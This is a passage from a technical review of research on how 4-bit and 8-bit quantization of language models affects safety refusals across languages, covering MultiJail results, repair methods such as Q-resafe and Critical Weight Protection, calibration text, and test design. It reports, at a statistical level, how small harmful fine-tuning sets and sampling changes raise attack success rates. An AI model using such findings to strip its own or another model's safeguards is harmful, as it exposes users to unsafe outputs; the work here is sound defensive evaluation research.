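Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested such a build in a side experiment in *Lost in Refusal*, which is mainly about how training on harmless data affects safety. They loaded Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model from Cohere with 3.35 billion weights, in the 4-bit NF4 format. The models answered 291 MultiJail prompts in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, and an automatic safety classifier flagged replies it rated unsafe or controversial.

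The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged replies rose when the researchers switched from 16 bits to NF4.

| Model | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +5.5 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| After training on harmless data | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +4.8 |

In the original model, English had the largest rise and the only statistically significant one, which is the opposite of what the language claim predicts. The researchers then trained the model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. After that training, English had the smallest rise and Swahili, which was not in the training data, had the largest. These figures are averages over three training runs, while the original model's come from a single run.

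The additional training added a small set of separate weights, which stayed at higher precision, and left the weights that NF4 rounded unchanged. The rounding error was therefore the same in both rows, but the pattern of its effects across languages differed between them. This fits the idea that damage depends on which replies were already close to changing, though the researchers did not test that.

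The Swahili figures are weak because the classifier agreed with human labels less than 80% of the time in that language. In each of the other three languages, it agreed on at least 80% of 30 replies. When the researchers took the Swahili replies it had not flagged, translated them into English and ran it again, the share of flagged replies from the original 16-bit model rose from about 6% to 17.9%. The classifier had probably missed many harmful replies in Swahili, and it could have missed different numbers before and after quantization.

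The results also suggest that general ability may weaken before safety does. A second 4-bit method lowered the original model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 54.5% to 51.2%, about as much as NF4 did, with no detectable loss of safety. The share of flagged replies, averaged over the four languages, changed by 0.2 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.5). The study does not break down the knowledge scores by language, so it lacks the same control as the one by Al Hakim and colleagues.

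### The experiment that would close the gap

A student in Mumbai has proposed a study that would include the two missing elements, low-resource languages and a capability control. The funding request, *quantization and the multilingual safety gap*, is on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. The study would compare 16-bit and NF4 versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten languages, using MultiJail to measure safety and Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, to measure ability. The student would then check whether refusals fell more than reading scores in the same language.

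If they did, the next step would be to look at the models' activations, which could indicate whether a compressed model no longer recognises a harmful request or still recognises it but fails to refuse. According to Manifund, the software was ready and the core experiment needed only $500 of computing time. The project page listed no bids or results.

The design addresses the right question, but 315 prompts may be too few to answer it. When two versions of a model answer the same prompts, the standard error of D is approximately

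√[(c_L + c_E) / n]

where c_L and c_E are the shares of labels that change in the other language and in English, and n is the number of prompts per language. In Kaya's experiments with 4-bit builds, up to 18% of labels changed. If that happened in both languages, the standard error with 315 prompts would be 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of five points, about the average in Korean and Arabic, the study would need roughly 1,100 prompts per language. Subtracting the reading score would raise that number further.

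The starting rates also matter, because researchers can't assume which language has the weaker safeguards before compression. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. It also found that models' responses were more uncertain in low-resource languages, which is another reason to compare requests that the original model refuses by similar margins in each language.

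Each reply would need one of at least three labels: refusal, harmful answer or unusable text. The study would also need harmless requests in every language, as in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. Speakers of each language would have to check a sample of the labels, especially where automatic judges are weak.

The study would also need several 4-bit builds of each model, because safety can differ between builds at the same precision. Two of them could use GPTQ, one calibrated on English and the other on a multilingual mix, to test whether the calibration text causes any extra loss.

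## Attempts to keep refusals intact during compression

A repair that restores refusals can show what compression removed. If an hour of training brings back a 4-bit model's refusals, for example, four bits are enough to store them. But some repairs may simply make a model more likely to refuse in general, which would also work on an undamaged model. Testing the repaired model on harmless requests helps to tell the two apart, because a model that has only become more likely to refuse will decline more of those too.

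### Training a build on the original's replies

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from four quantization methods before trying to repair it. AWQ involves no training, while AQLM tunes the model after rounding, LLM-QAT trains all the weights at low precision, and QLoRA trains small added matrices on top of a rounded model.

The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests from AdvBench. After tuning on harmless conversations, the 4-bit versions complied with 16.9% (LLM-QAT), 18.5% (AQLM) and 42.3% (QLoRA). Some of that rise may come from the tuning, since even slight fine-tuning can weaken a full-precision model's safeguards. The next table shows attack success after tuning on harmful examples.

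| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2% | 93.8% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The examples caused most of the damage here, since they also removed most of the refusals at 16 bits. The 4-bit builds did 21 to 35 points worse than the 16-bit model after 10 examples, but only 2 to 15 points worse after 100.

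Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ, but they measured it while varying how the model samples its words, which is itself an attack. The 16-bit model already complied with 25.1% of requests under the same sampling setting, so the rise was 17 points. The 8-bit AWQ build reached 39.1%. If rounding error had caused the rise, the 8-bit build should have done much better, because an 8-bit grid is 17 times finer than a 4-bit one.

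The Q-resafe repair has three steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantized build. Treat the original's reply, y₊, as the better one and the build's reply, y₋, as the worse one.
2. Score each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L on a set of replies would change without that weight. Select the top 60%.
3. Train a correction to the selected weights, rounded to the build's own precision, by minimising

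−E log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

π₀ is the build before repair, π is the build after it, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the repaired build becomes more likely to give the original's reply and less likely to give its own earlier reply. This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

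One pass through harmless conversations lowered attack success to 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU hours. Training all the weights lowered it to 1.6% in 2.1 hours, while training only the top 20% left it at 13.9%. These results do not suggest that refusals depend on a small set of weights. Ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both lowered attack success on the QLoRA build to 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 hours and Q-resafe took 1.2, so selecting weights mainly saved time.

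Four-bit weights can therefore store refusals, and even a 2-bit model complied with only 12.4% of requests after repair. But the repaired model learned from the original model's replies, so this result doesn't show that refusals survived rounding. Chen and colleagues checked usefulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, neither of which is designed to detect over-refusal.

### Changing what the rounding tries to preserve

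Quantization methods usually try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tried to keep the quantized model's outputs away from those of the untuned model that preceded the chat model. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone.

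Their method first reshapes each layer without changing what it computes:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

W holds the weights, X the inputs and T an adjustable matrix. A good T spreads out unusually large values so that rounding does less harm. Wee and colleagues chose T by minimising

KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) − 0.75 · KL(p_base ‖ p_quant)

where KL measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term covers the chat model's 500 most probable tokens. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the untuned model disagree most. The method needed no safety data, only 128 Wikipedia samples, and took 26 minutes for a 7B model, compared with 22 minutes without the second term.

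Compressing Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions from 62.6% to 57.5% without the second term and to 60.1% with it, so the term recovered about half of the loss. General knowledge fell from 68.3% to about 62.7% either way. Without the second term, the model lost about as much general knowledge as safety knowledge, which is evidence against selective damage to safety knowledge.

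The gain was smaller in Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points). The 2.6-point gain in Llama-3.1 may be an overestimate, because it comes from a weight of 0.75, the best-scoring of the five weights that Wee and colleagues tried. A weight of 0.5 scored only 58.1%.

SafetyBench scores are also weak evidence about refusals. The untuned Qwen2-7B scored 61.9%, against 69.4% for the chat model, so most of the score does not depend on chat or safety training. Wee and colleagues tested harmful requests only on Qwen2-7B, where their build had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared.

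### Using quantization to undo fine-tuning

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to repair a different kind of damage, the loss of refusals when a developer fine-tunes a chat model. They began with the original chat model and trained a linear classifier at each layer to separate the activations h of harmful and harmless prompts. They then quantized the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, choosing each layer's scaling and clipping to minimise

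(1 − y) ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y λ log(1 + exp(−(v · ĥ + b)))

Hats mark rounded values, v and b define the classifier, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss keeps the layer's output close to its original value for harmless prompts (y = 0) and pushes the activation further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary for harmful ones (y = 1).

When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included 5% harmful examples, its harmful score on AdvBench rose to 40.4%. Their quantization method then lowered the score to 7.9%, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 48.0% to 47.2%. The process took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

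The improvement probably comes from the second term of the loss, because ordinary 8-bit rounding has little effect on refusals, but the main comparison includes no plain 8-bit build to confirm this. If so, scaling and clipping alone can change refusals greatly without much effect on general knowledge. That fits Kaya's finding that the pattern of the rounding error matters as well as its size. The result is weaker evidence of what rounding destroys, because fine-tuning caused the damage here. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, which would not show whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

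*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a related way to repair fine-tuned 4-bit models, by projecting the fine-tuned additions back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

### Keeping sensitive weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection, the method that Al Hakim and colleagues proposed, leaves some weights unrounded. It measures how sensitive a loss L is to each weight θ by the average squared gradient over 128 examples, and compares harmful requests with ordinary ones:

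I(θ) = mean of (∂L/∂θ)²

score(θ) = I_safety(θ) − I_general(θ)

The safety examples come from AdvBench and the general ones from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Al Hakim and colleagues add a similar score for fairness. They keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and use AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits.

The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before any overhead. An ordinary 8-bit build is smaller, and in the same study most 8-bit builds lost only about one percentage point in safe replies. The protected builds are therefore a poor way to save memory, but the table shows surprising results for their share of safe replies to MultiJail prompts.

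| Model | Language | Original | Protected build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 89.1% |

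The protected build of Llama scored 51 points higher in Korean than the original, although the two differ only by rounding error in the 40% of weights with the lowest scores. If the method only preserved safeguards, the protected builds would match their originals.

Much of that rise came from prompts that the original Llama had answered with invalid text. More than half of its Korean replies were invalid, and 26.3% were harmful. If every harmful reply had become a refusal, the share of safe replies would have reached only 41.6%, so at least 24.5 points of the rise must have come from prompts with invalid replies. The same calculation for Arabic gives at least 35 of the 57 points gained.

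There is no obvious reason why rounding some weights would improve a model's Korean, so a fault in the baseline seems more likely. Aziz and colleagues reported refusal rates for the same uncompressed model that are closer to the protected build's scores than to the original's. A difference in prompt format or software could have worsened the original's replies but not the protected build's. Running the original in the protected build's software would test this.

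The build may also have become more likely to refuse. Llama's safe replies rose by seven points in English, where almost none of the original's replies were invalid, and Qwen's rose by eight to nine points in Korean and Arabic. Rounding can have this effect by chance, as in Kaya's 4-bit Llama build. The choice of weights could also contribute, since AWQ rounds those that matter more for ordinary requests than for harmful ones, which might weaken the model's tendency to answer. That is a guess, and the score doesn't show whether a weight promotes refusal or opposes it, because squaring a gradient removes its sign.

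None of the study's benchmarks measures over-refusal. In English, the protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 66.8%, so it had not started refusing many ordinary English requests. The study did no such check in Korean or Arabic, where a model that refused every request would have scored 100% on MultiJail.

Al Hakim and colleagues also protected smaller shares of Llama's weights, but tested those builds only in English. With 20% of the weights kept at 16 bits, for an average of 6.4 bits per weight, attack success on HEx-PHI was 6.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original model and 9.0% for plain AWQ. Plain AWQ had not raised attack success on this test, so there was no damage to repair, and the three-point drop from the original amounts to nine prompts. Protecting a random 20% or 60% of the weights would show whether it matters which weights are protected.

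### Calibration text in more languages

Changing the calibration text is a less demanding repair, since it needs no extra training or bits. The table gives some of Chimoto and colleagues' perplexity results for 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B. The "ten languages" sample contained equal amounts of text from each language they tested.

| Test language | Plain rounding, no sample text | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, Swahili text | GPTQ, ten languages |
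|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Swahili | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Yoruba | 12.6 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Hausa | 15.7 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 14.3 |
| Average of ten | 19.6 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 18.1 |

GPTQ calibrated on English text did worse than plain rounding in all nine other languages. Calibrating on English can therefore leave other languages worse off than not calibrating at all. When calibrated on the ten-language sample, GPTQ beat plain rounding in every language, including English.

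Matching the calibration text to the test language does not always help. With GPTQ, Swahili calibration text made results worse even in Swahili, whereas text in isiXhosa, a related language, improved Swahili perplexity to 7.8. Chimoto and colleagues attribute the failure to the Swahili sample's activations, which covered a narrower range than those of the test text. With AWQ, the choice of calibration language mattered much less, and matching it to the test language usually helped.

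The full-precision figures from this experiment need some caution. In six of the ten languages, the AWQ build calibrated on English had lower perplexity than the 16-bit model, but rounding should not lower perplexity. Comparisons between calibration texts under the same method are safer. Changing the calibration text also had a modest effect on tasks. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a story rose from 65.0% with English text to 65.8% with the ten-language sample.

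Chimoto and colleagues, Marie and Fujita, and Borgersen and Goodwin varied the calibration language but did not measure refusals. There is some reason to expect that calibration language affects refusals, since the extra loss of safe replies in Korean and Arabic was larger on average under GPTQ than under AWQ, and GPTQ is also more sensitive to the language of the calibration sample. But GPTQ may just have done more damage in those builds, so a test would have to compare GPTQ builds that differ only in their calibration text.

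### Testing a build against its original

A developer should test the exact file that users will run. The original must answer the same prompts in the same software, with the same prompt format, length limit and judge. Kaya's test for a net shift, McNemar's test, has the approximate form

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of prompts on which the build became harmful and c the number on which it stopped being harmful. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5 build had 68 changes towards harm and 33 away from it, so z is 3.5. If 15% of labels change, about 470 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of five points.

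An 8-bit build can serve as the null baseline, as in Kaya's experiment. If its results shift as much as the 4-bit build's, the developer should suspect the software or the judge before the rounding.

The test also needs about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and some of the harmless prompts should sound dangerous. For a repaired build, the test prompts should come from a different source than the repair data. Chen and colleagues used AdvBench for both their harmful tuning examples and their testing.

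The languages tested should include at least one besides English in which the original model refuses nearly as often as it does in English, so that a loss is easy to compare. The others should be languages that the build's users speak. Each language needs its own harmless prompts, a short test of ability and a speaker to check a sample of the labels. Testing the original, the 8-bit build and the 4-bit build on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of three languages would produce 9,000 replies.

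The developer should check the refusal rates themselves as well as how much compression changes them. For example, a compressed Qwen2.5-7B could refuse almost nothing in Amharic even if its refusal rate exactly matched the original model's.
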